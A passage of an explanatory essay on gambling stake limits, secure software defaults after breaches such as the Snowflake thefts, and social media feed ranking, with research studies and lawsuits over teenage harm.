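| Online slot | £2 | 2.5 seconds | 4% | £115.20 |
| Online slot | £5 | 5 seconds | 4% | £144 |
| Online slot | £2 | 5 seconds | 4% | £57.60 |
| Betting-shop roulette | £100 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette | £2 | 20 seconds | 2.7% | £9.72 |

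Halving the speed of play reduces the average loss as much as halving the stake, and doing both cuts it to a quarter. These averages assume that the player never pauses, though real players do. Results also vary widely within a single hour. Somebody who bets £100 on red 180 times will lose £486 on average, but about one time in six he will lose more than £1,800.

A player who starts with £100 and plays until it is gone will last 500 spins on average at £5 a spin, or about 21 minutes. At £2 a spin he will last 1,250 spins, or 52 minutes. The lower stake gives him more time to stop before he has lost the money, but it does not make the game fair or less absorbing, and it may even keep him there longer.

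### "When the fun stops, stop"

In 2015 several large British bookmakers launched their own version of "drink responsibly", the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", with the word "fun" in larger letters than the rest. Philip Newall and colleagues tested it on 506 football fans, who could place small real bets on matches. Those who saw the message bet 41 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who didn't, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Newall's team published larger randomised experiments in 2022, some with online roulette, and again found no sign that the slogan reduced betting. By then the industry had switched to "Take time to think". Newall's group tested that too and found no benefit.

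Messages that interrupt play do slightly better. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Griffiths studied an online casino that began showing a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Of about 4,200 sessions that reached the message, 45 ended there, compared with 5 that ended at the same point before the casino introduced it. About 99 percent of sessions continued past the message. These experiments measured immediate behaviour and can't rule out that years of messages change attitudes, as publicity against drunk driving may have done with the help of police checkpoints.

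### Stake and speed limits

Gambling operators in New South Wales paid for one of the best experiments on limits, in which a University of Sydney team that included Blaszczynski tested altered machines with 779 gamblers in clubs and hotels. Slower reels and restrictions on banknotes did little for problem gamblers. On machines with a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, people played for less time, placed fewer bets, lost less, drank less and smoked less. The team concluded in 2005 that the lower maximum bet was the only change likely to help problem gamblers.

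The Productivity Commission recommended a $1 bet limit in 2010. It estimated that intensive play could cost up to about $1,200 an hour and expected the limit to cut this to $120. Australian clubs campaigned against federal intervention, and in 2012 the government abandoned a related plan to make players set a loss limit in advance.

Britain went further with roulette machines in betting shops, where a customer could stake £100 every 20 seconds. The bookmakers first accepted a softer rule that required customers to have an account or speak to staff before betting more than £50. Many bet just under £50 instead. In 2018 the government announced a £2 maximum, which the bookmakers strongly opposed. It took effect in April 2019, after a minister resigned over a delay. The shops' income from machines fell by more than a third in the following year. William Hill planned to close about 700 shops,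 and by 2024 Britain had fewer than 6,000 betting shops, down from about 8,300, though the pandemic and the move to online betting account for part of the decline.

The limit therefore greatly reduced spending on the most expensive machines. It is harder to tell whether it reduced addiction, because it started across Great Britain on the same day, leaving no region for comparison. Some customers moved to the slot games in the same shops, and those games already had a £2 maximum.

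Rules for online games came later. From October 2021 the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, required at least 2.5 seconds per slot spin and banned autoplay and the celebration of losses as wins. Maximum stakes followed in 2025, at £5 a spin from April for adults aged 25 and over and £2 from May for those aged 18 to 24. Operators' income from online slots kept growing in the following months, which rules out any large fall in the public's total losses. It does not show that the limit failed, because the limit affects only the heaviest staking and most spins had always been for much less than £5. A rise in the tax on online casino games from 21 to 40 percent in April 2026 makes the effect of the stake limit even harder to isolate. Germany has had stricter rules since 2021, with a limit of €1 a spin and at least 5 seconds between spins.

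Norway made the most drastic change. It banned banknotes in slot machines in 2006, removed the machines in July 2007, and later introduced state-run ones with compulsory loss limits. Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the removal and found that they gambled less afterward, with little sign that they had moved to illegal machines.

### Most players and the illegal sites

Operators reply that limits punish the many for the problems of a few. In the Gambling Survey for Great Britain for 2024, 2.7 percent of adults scored as problem gamblers, while an earlier health survey that used face-to-face interviews found well under 1 percent. The true figure is uncertain because people may hide a gambling problem from an interviewer, and gamblers may be more willing than others to answer a survey about gambling. Either way, most players come to no serious harm. But these figures cover all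 adults, including people who only buy lottery tickets. The Productivity Commission estimated that about 15 percent of Australians who played machines every week were problem gamblers. A low maximum stake also does not affect most players, because they never bet that much.

The industry's stronger reply is that heavy gamblers will move to unlicensed sites, which have no limits and may not pay out. In a report for the British trade association, PwC estimated that such sites' share of online stakes rose from 1.2 percent in 2019 to 2.3 percent in 2020. The rise came before Britain limited online stakes, and the pandemic had closed betting shops. In Germany, an industry-commissioned study put the illegal share of online gambling at about half, but the regulator's estimates are far lower. Nobody can observe the illegal market directly, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

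A £5 stake limit would still help if some gamblers switched to illegal sites. Suppose that ten people each stake £20 a spin on a licensed slot, with the same speed and edge as before, and each lose an average of £1,152 an hour. The limit cuts this to £288. If two of the ten move to an illegal site and still lose £1,152 an hour each, the group's losses fall by 60 percent. To cancel the benefit, the illegal site would have to do those two four times as much harm as the licensed one did before the limit. Heroin was that much worse than OxyContin, particularly once dealers began mixing it with fentanyl. An illegal casino can ruin a gambler who has excluded himself from every licensed one, but no study has shown a difference on that scale.

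## Software from 1999: careless users and secure defaults

Investigators can often trace a break-in on an office network to an employee who chose a weak password, clicked on a link or put off an update. For years, security departments and software companies concluded that users were careless and needed more rules and training. Employees gain nothing from being hacked, so persuading them to be careful should be easier than persuading gamblers.

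### Why people wrote their passwords down

For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse asked office workers how they chose, remembered and used passwords. They received 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from people in organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and at a construction firm.

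Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. Many blamed the rules. One employee said he had to write his password down because of the rule that he change it every month. Half of the respondents used a series such as name1, name2 and name3, which satisfied the rule, but people mixed up the versions and wrote those down too.

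Both organisations had stopped issuing computer-generated passwords and let staff choose their own, but rarely explained how to choose a good one. One man thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. He was picturing a person typing guesses, but password-cracking software tries whole lists of words and names. The security departments told staff as little as possible because they believed information helps attackers. They then took the poor passwords as proof that users were "inherently insecure" and made the rules stricter.

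The study was small, and Adams and Sasse did not count break-ins, so they could not show that better rules would have prevented any. Not all the users were blameless, and one cheerfully admitted using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. But staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

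Official advice took the opposite view for more than a decade. In 2003 Bill Burr of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told administrators to require capitals, numbers and special characters in passwords and to make people change them often. "Much of what I did I now regret," he said in 2017, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, where Sasse worked. NIST rewrote the guidance that year, and its 2025 edition tells organisations not to force regular changes.

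### Software sold "as is"

An employer with bad password rules suffers when somebody breaks in, but software makers' licence terms mostly protected them from paying for failures. Opening the package or clicking a button meant accepting the program "as is" and agreeing to a limit on what the buyer could claim. Microsoft's American licence for Windows XP capped the company's liability at the price of the software or five dollars, whichever was greater. AI companies now put similar limits in their terms of use.

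American courts usually enforced these terms. In 2000, Washington State's Supreme Court decided a case in which a construction company, Mortenson, had used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug had made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug and had already given some customers a corrected version. Mortenson had done nothing wrong, but the court enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

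Ordinary product liability law was little help either, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage, and most software failures only cost people money. Software makers therefore had less reason to find flaws before release, and customers had to install the fixes.

### A firewall that was already on

Customers often installed fixes late. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had released a fix for six months earlier. Slammer also infected some of Microsoft's own machines, which makes it harder to blame lazy administrators.

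Home users had even less chance of keeping up. In August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft released a fix, the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers without their owners clicking on anything. A year later the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, estimated that an unprotected Windows PC without the latest updates lasted about 20 minutes on the internet before something infected it. Someone who bought a computer and went straight online to download the updates might be infected before they finished.

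Windows XP already included a firewall, which blocks connections the computer hasn't asked for. It would have kept Blaster off most home PCs, but Microsoft had left it switched off, and few owners knew it was there. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update that turned the firewall on by default. Experts could still turn it off, but people no longer had to know what a firewall was to be protected by one.

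Two-step login shows how much difference a default can make. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Twitter left the choice to its users, and in the second half of 2020 only 2.3 percent of active accounts had it turned on. Google enrolled more than 150 million people automatically and reported in early 2022 that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. That is the company's own figure, but a campaign urging the other 97.7 percent of Twitter users to turn on two-step login would probably not have achieved as much.

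Attackers adapt to new defaults, much as people addicted to OxyContin looked for another drug. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while use of certain other file types nearly tripled. The overall benefit is hard to measure, but unlike heroin, the substitutes weren't obviously more dangerous than what they replaced.

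### Teaching staff not to click

Many employers also send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get people to click on a link. Anyone who clicks sees a page of advice instead of losing a password. Early studies found that this training worked, but most used volunteers in a laboratory or lacked a control group.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed a much better test at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails between January and October 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

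The click rate among trained employees was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. After adjusting for the type of email and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated a relative reduction of 9.5 percent. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Of every 1,000 people who got the vacation email, about 310 clicked without training and 308 with it, and a single click may be enough for an attacker.

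Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, so the problem wasn't confined to a careless few. Only those who clicked received training, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson did 19 percent better afterward, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The hospital system also required a yearly security course, and people who had just taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it many months before. Since nearly everyone took the course, the trial can't show how staff with no training would have behaved. A 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another company had found that training people after they clicked had no benefit and even did some harm.

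IBM found in 2023 that phishing was the starting point of 16 percent of data breaches. If training prevented 9.5 percent of those, it would prevent about 1.5 percent of all breaches. A physical security key addresses the same problem through design. It responds only to the web address where its owner registered it, so a fake site gets nothing a thief can use, even if the employee is fooled. Google said in 2018 that phishers had not taken over any of its 85,000 employees' work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Google had no control group and a large security budget, so other measures may have contributed to that result.

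### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake, an American company, stores and analyses data for other businesses. From April 2024 a criminal group used stolen passwords to enter more than 100 of its customers' accounts, copy the data and demand money, according to Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts (Cybersecurity Dive). Mandiant notified about 165 "potentially exposed" organisations (CRN, *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*), and later reports often treated that number as a count of thefts. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T.

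Snowflake and the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike said in a joint statement that they had found no evidence of a "vulnerability, misconfiguration, or breach" of Snowflake's platform. The thieves had targeted users who logged in with a password alone, and Snowflake urged customers to enforce two-step login on all accounts.

That was accurate but incomplete. Malicious software on computers that did not belong to Snowflake had stolen most of the passwords. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* lists other lapses by customers, who typically hadn't changed old passwords or had let people log in from almost anywhere. (Regular changes make people choose worse passwords, but they do help against a password stolen long ago.) Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the thieves had copies.

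But customers would have had trouble following Snowflake's advice. Two-step login was off by default, and CIO Dive reported that administrators could not force their staff to use it. Each employee had to sign up individually. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), a customer's chief information officer complains that administrators could only keep reminding people. Customers could route logins through their own company's sign-on system and require a second step there, or limit access to trusted networks, but Snowflake could change the rule for everyone at once.

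Snowflake had made the same mistake. It acknowledged that the thieves had entered a former employee's demonstration account, which had no two-step login but held no sensitive data.

Snowflake began changing the product in July 2024, about six weeks after it disclosed the attacks. The later dates in the table come from the company's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, as of May 2026.

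| Date | Rule on two-step login |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Each user decides, and administrators can't require it |
| July 2024 | Administrators can require it for everyone in an account |
| October 2024 | On by default for people in new accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Required for anyone using a password on Snowflake's own web interface |
| May to July 2026 | Required for all new users with passwords, including those who connect through other programs |
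| August to October 2026 | Required for everyone who uses a password |

In December 2024 Snowflake promised to block password-only logins by November 2025, so the change is running almost a year late. It exempts trial accounts and "reader" accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders. When Snowflake made the promise, it declined to say how many customers still relied on passwords alone, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Without that number, people outside the company can't tell how much the new defaults have achieved.

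The delay had a practical reason. Snowflake (2025) interviewed more than 100 customers about the obstacles to adopting two-step login, and one was business software that connects to the database and accepts only a password. If Snowflake had blocked passwords overnight, some customers' daily reports would have stopped. It is harder to explain why Snowflake did not at least give administrators the choice earlier. An outside expert in TechTarget's *Experts weigh in on Snowflake database MFA features* guessed that the company wanted logging in to be easy.

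People whose data the thieves took have sued. In October 2025 Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, let negligence claims by credit unions go ahead against Snowflake and Ticketmaster, holding that they had plausibly alleged a duty to protect data from foreseeable harm (American Banker's *Credit unions win round against Snowflake in data breach case*). Later that month he did the same for parents and students from Los Angeles schools (Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). Their theory, which resembles Larsen's against GM, is that a thief caused the break-in but the company could have expected thieves and made their job harder. Morris has not ruled on whether Snowflake was negligent. Customers and staff of Advance Auto Parts, who had also sued, dropped their claims in December 2025 in a joint motion with the company.

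### The American pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already launched a programme to change such defaults, called Secure by Design, in April 2023. It was based on the principle that software makers, not customers, should carry the main burden of security. The agency had no power to impose this, so in May 2024 it asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge. Signatories promised to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of two-step login, fewer default passwords and better installation of security updates.

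About 140 companies had signed by the following month, and Snowflake joined later that summer. The total eventually reached about 300, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Snowflake cited the pledge when it announced its new rules, but it had also just suffered the thefts and was facing lawsuits, so the rules can't be credited to the pledge alone. Companies that broke the pledge faced no penalty.

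Two of the programme's leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, leaving its future in doubt. In June President Trump amended his predecessor's order to remove provisions that would have required software suppliers to send the government proof of secure development for verification. CISA lost more than a third of its staff that year, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026), and a voluntary programme depends on staff who keep asking companies what they have done. A senior official insisted that the agency remained highly functional (SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*).

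### Binding rules in Europe

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's websites with traffic. Owners of the hijacked devices usually noticed nothing and lost nothing, so they had no reason to change the password even if they knew how. Since April 29, 2024, Britain has barred companies that sell connected consumer devices from giving them all the same password, or one that is easy to guess. Companies must also publish how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

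The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers almost any product with software that can connect to a network, whether a business or a household buys it. Manufacturers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Where possible, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

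The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which decides when injured people can claim compensation. Member states must apply the new version to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and makers can't use a licence to escape liability. If a hacker exploits a defect, the maker still owes the victim full compensation for the damage the directive covers. In 2005, Congress chose the opposite rule for many gun cases by making the criminal the sole legal cause of the harm.

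Neither European law would have done much about the Snowflake thefts. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves stand-alone cloud services to other legislation. The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but copying a customer's records doesn't destroy or corrupt them.

### The vendors' objections

Software makers argue that these duties are expensive. The European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost about €29 billion and that the law would reduce the cost of security incidents to companies by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. But the Commission was promoting its own proposal, and nobody knows yet how many incidents the rules will prevent. The paperwork will also be harder for small firms than for Microsoft.

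Open-source code raised a more serious problem. Unpaid volunteers write much of the software that companies build into their products. Thousands of commercial programs contained Log4j when researchers found a dangerous flaw in it in December 2021, and a handful of mostly unpaid people maintained it. Open-source organisations feared that the first draft of the Act would hold volunteers to the same requirements as the companies that profited from their work. The final text exempts people who publish code without a commercial purpose and puts light duties on foundations that support open-source code. A company that sells a product containing such code is responsible for the whole product.

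Automatic updates can also do damage. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, one of the firms that had investigated the Snowflake thefts, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The affected customers had done everything right. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike responded that its contract limited any liability to a few million. In 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed.

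The vendors' best argument is that only the customer can do some things. A cloud company can't know that an employee resigned on Friday and should lose access, or which of a bank's files are secret. Vendors call this division of work shared responsibility. Kaustubh Medhe of the security firm Cyble told CIO Dive that putting too much of the burden on vendors might be an overcorrection. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos, another security firm, replied in effect that customers who keep choosing badly should no longer get to choose.

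Medhe's worry is reasonable, but a customer is still responsible for deciding who gets an account when the vendor turns on two-step login. The revised European directive also lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the user carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the damage.

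## Social media from 2016: bad actors and the design of feeds

Facebook blamed outsiders for abusing its platform during the 2016 US presidential election. It treated the abuse as a security problem and said it would get better at catching the people responsible. In September 2017 it disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably operating from Russia, had spent some $100,000 on 3,000 advertisements. It later estimated that unpaid posts from the same operation, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, might have reached 126 million people.

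### Finding and removing bad actors

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube came to blame many of their troubles on bad actors. They pointed to terrorists recruiting, extremists inciting violence and predators looking for children, and promised to find and delete the accounts. In 2018 Facebook began announcing its removals of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its name for groups of accounts that work together to hide who is behind them. Facebook based these removals on deception, regardless of how its own software had spread the posts.

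The platforms took on the policing themselves, which gun manufacturers never offered to do. Facebook said it had 30,000 people working on safety and security by the end of 2018, and it removed 3.2 billion fake accounts between April and September 2019. Its parent company, now called Meta, was still using the same language after it lost a child-safety case in August 2026, when it spoke of "the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors and harmful content", according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

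Russian agents did post on Twitter, but they may not have changed many minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked survey responses from about 1,500 Americans to their Twitter accounts and reported in 2023 that 1 percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian posts. Most of those exposed were already strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting, but the sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect, and it covered only Twitter.

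The account was also incomplete about extremists, who wrote the posts but gained most of their new members through Facebook's recommendations. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal published parts of a 2016 internal Facebook presentation that attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools.

### Clegg's answer to the critics

By 2021 many critics were blaming the feed itself. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Facebook's global affairs, replied that March in his essay "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango". He argued that people's feeds depend heavily on their own choices, such as whom they befriend, which pages they follow and what they comment on. He added that advertisers dislike appearing next to hateful posts, so Facebook had no commercial reason to promote them. He also announced controls that made it easier to pick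 favourite sources or see the newest posts first.

Clegg gave ordinary customers a share of the responsibility for what they saw, much as casinos do when they urge people to gamble responsibly; he wasn't blaming criminals. Whether that is fair depends on how the software uses customers' choices.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees. It first collects posts that it could show, from friends, groups and increasingly from strangers. For each post it predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, react with an emoji, comment, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

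score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Facebook's feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In 2018 the company changed the weights used to calculate those scores to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal published, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

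| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score with the 2018 weights | Score if every action earns 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| An angry post about immigration | 5% | 8% | 4% | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| A notice about roadworks | 4% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The angry post ranks well above the holiday photo under the 2018 weights, but below it if every action counts the same. The probabilities come from the woman's past arguments with such posts. Clegg was therefore right that her behaviour shapes her feed, but Facebook chose the weights. The formula doesn't measure whether she was glad to have seen the post, and she may comment because it annoys her.

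Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts that drew many "angry" emojis were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. In September 2020, the company cut the emoji's weight in its feed ranking to zero. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they used Facebook as much as before.

### Experiments on the ranking

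Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Clegg's argument fairly directly in a 2025 study. They showed 806 Twitter users both the posts the algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts the algorithm picked contained more anger and hostility toward the other side than the newest ones. Readers said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the newest ones.

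The largest tests of whether ranked feeds make people more polarised took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either to the usual feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation or political knowledge. The newest-first feed had less uncivil content on Facebook but more posts from untrustworthy sources. People on it spent much less time on the platform, and some of the Instagram users' time went to TikTok and YouTube.

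In a companion experiment with 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. They measured eight kinds of political attitude and detected no change in any.

These are good experiments, but they don't fully rule out harm from the algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation, so the standard feed was tamer than normal. Three months at the height of a presidential campaign may also be too short, and too late, to undo the effects of years of use. And an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect effects that depend on everyone's feed changing, such as politicians learning to write angrier posts.

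Two newer studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the feed without the company's help. For ten days of the 2024 campaign, it used a language model to identify posts hostile to the other party or to democracy and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up about two points colder. The team compared this to three years of change in how the American public feels about the opposing party, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

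Germain Gauthier and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2026, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not move back. This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

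That asymmetry might explain some of the null results from 2020, because the volunteers who left the ranked feed kept the friends and pages it had helped them find, but nobody ran the opposite test on Facebook. All these studies enrolled adults and mostly measured politics, so the most relevant finding for the lawsuits about teenagers is that ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform longer.

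### Predators and compulsive use

Those lawsuits involve two kinds of harm. In one, an adult uses the platform to find a child and solicit pictures or sex. In the other, a teenager scrolls until two in the morning, sleeps badly and feels worse, though nobody meant to harm her. Removing bad actors is an obvious remedy for the first kind of harm but doesn't address the second.

Design matters even with predators. They may ignore a company's rules, but the company can stop suggesting children to them. An internal Instagram presentation from 2019, which came out at an antitrust trial in 2025, examined accounts whose behaviour looked like grooming. Minors made up 27 percent of the accounts that Instagram suggested to those users, compared with 7 percent of the accounts it suggested to adults in general. Meta replied that the document was old and that it had since tightened its protections.

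In a 2021 internal Meta survey, about 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had worked on the survey, presented the figures to Congress in 2023.

Meta's research on compulsive use and mental health is harder to interpret. In a 2019 slide that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of 12 issues, including anxiety and loneliness, more of the girls struggling with the issue said Instagram had helped than hurt. Both claims rely on teenagers' own accounts of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence of cause.

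In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a stronger test, asking people to stop using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings by school districts. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. The method did have a weakness, since people who know they have given something up may expect to feel better, but outsiders could not judge that for themselves until lawyers obtained the documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the states' investigation of Meta followed the newspaper reports of 2021, so the company's own research did much to bring about the lawsuits.

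### Suing over design

For years American platforms could usually get such suits dismissed early. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York applied the law to Matthew Herrick's suit against the dating app Grindr. His former boyfriend had made fake profiles of him on the app and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was badly designed because it had no effective way to stop this. The court held that his design claims were based on another user's content.

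*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Snapchat had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many young people believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin used it at 123 miles per hour shortly before their car left the road and hit a tree, killing all of them. Their parents sued Snap. The federal appeals court in San Francisco let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the manufacturer of a dangerous product, and their claim didn't depend on anyone posting the pictures.

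The driver in *Lemmon* was speeding, the kind of carelessness that car makers blamed for crashes in the 1920s. As in *Larsen*, the court did not treat the driver's conduct as settling what the manufacturer owed him. It decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claim, and left open whether Snap's speed filter was defective or had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter soon afterwards.

Ranking is a harder case than a speed filter because a feed consists of other people's posts. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. The federal appeals court in Richmond disagreed the next year and treated ranking as an ordinary part of publishing.

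Lawyers for teenagers based their claims on individual features of the platforms. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, allowed defect claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that were hard to delete. She barred defect claims over endless feeds, algorithms that promoted compulsive use and the lack of default time limits. The companies could still face claims that they had failed to warn people about those features.

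Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who supervises a separate group of cases in Los Angeles, sent the first of them to trial in November 2025. ZDNet Korea's *美 법원 "SNS 청소년 중독 소송, 정식 재판 간다* (2025) reports her view that a company can be liable for a design that exposes users to harmful content. At the hearing, the companies' lawyers argued mainly that the plaintiffs had too little evidence that endless scrolling, notifications and algorithms had directly caused the harm, according to Mekelburg and Spoto's *Meta, ByteDance, Google, Snap to face trial over youth addiction claims*.

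The appeals court in San Francisco rejected Meta's attempt to stop the federal trials on August 10, 2026. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The ruling meant that thousands of suits could go ahead (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims*, 2026).

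### Does social media harm teenagers?

Researchers disagree about the causation question that the companies raised. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even this small link might arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes the health of adolescents across the population.

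The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who made the opposite case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), replies that averages hide the effects on the heaviest users and on girls in particular. He also notes that teenage depression rose in several countries soon after smartphones spread. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers answer that many other things changed in those years.

Studies better suited to showing cause and effect find modest harm. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, starting in 2004, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Facebook had no ranked feed when it first spread, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused that effect. The researchers suspected that it came from students comparing themselves with one another.

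Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile, which that person might not notice, but it could matter across a whole country. If every teenager improved that much, and depression meant scoring as low as the bottom tenth do now, the share who were depressed would fall from 10 to about 9 percent, or by about 250,000 of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. But the participants were adults, and nobody knows whether teenagers would respond the same way.

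The evidence for compulsive use is firmer than the evidence that it causes illness. In a 2022 paper based on another experiment with adults, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that 31 percent of the time people spent on social media came from self-control problems. Participants who could set limits for themselves in advance used their phones less.

A jury, unlike a scientist, must decide whether one company's product was a substantial cause of one person's illness. A small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few people and none to most, and it is difficult to tell who those few are. Tourin faced the same problem with people thrown from cars in the 1950s, though his task was easier because a car crash happens on a known day.

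### The Los Angeles verdict and New Mexico's case

In the first such case to reach a jury, a young Californian known as K.G.M. said that social media apps had addicted her and caused anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Meta argued that she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media, and Google said that YouTube was a streaming service rather than a social network. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million.

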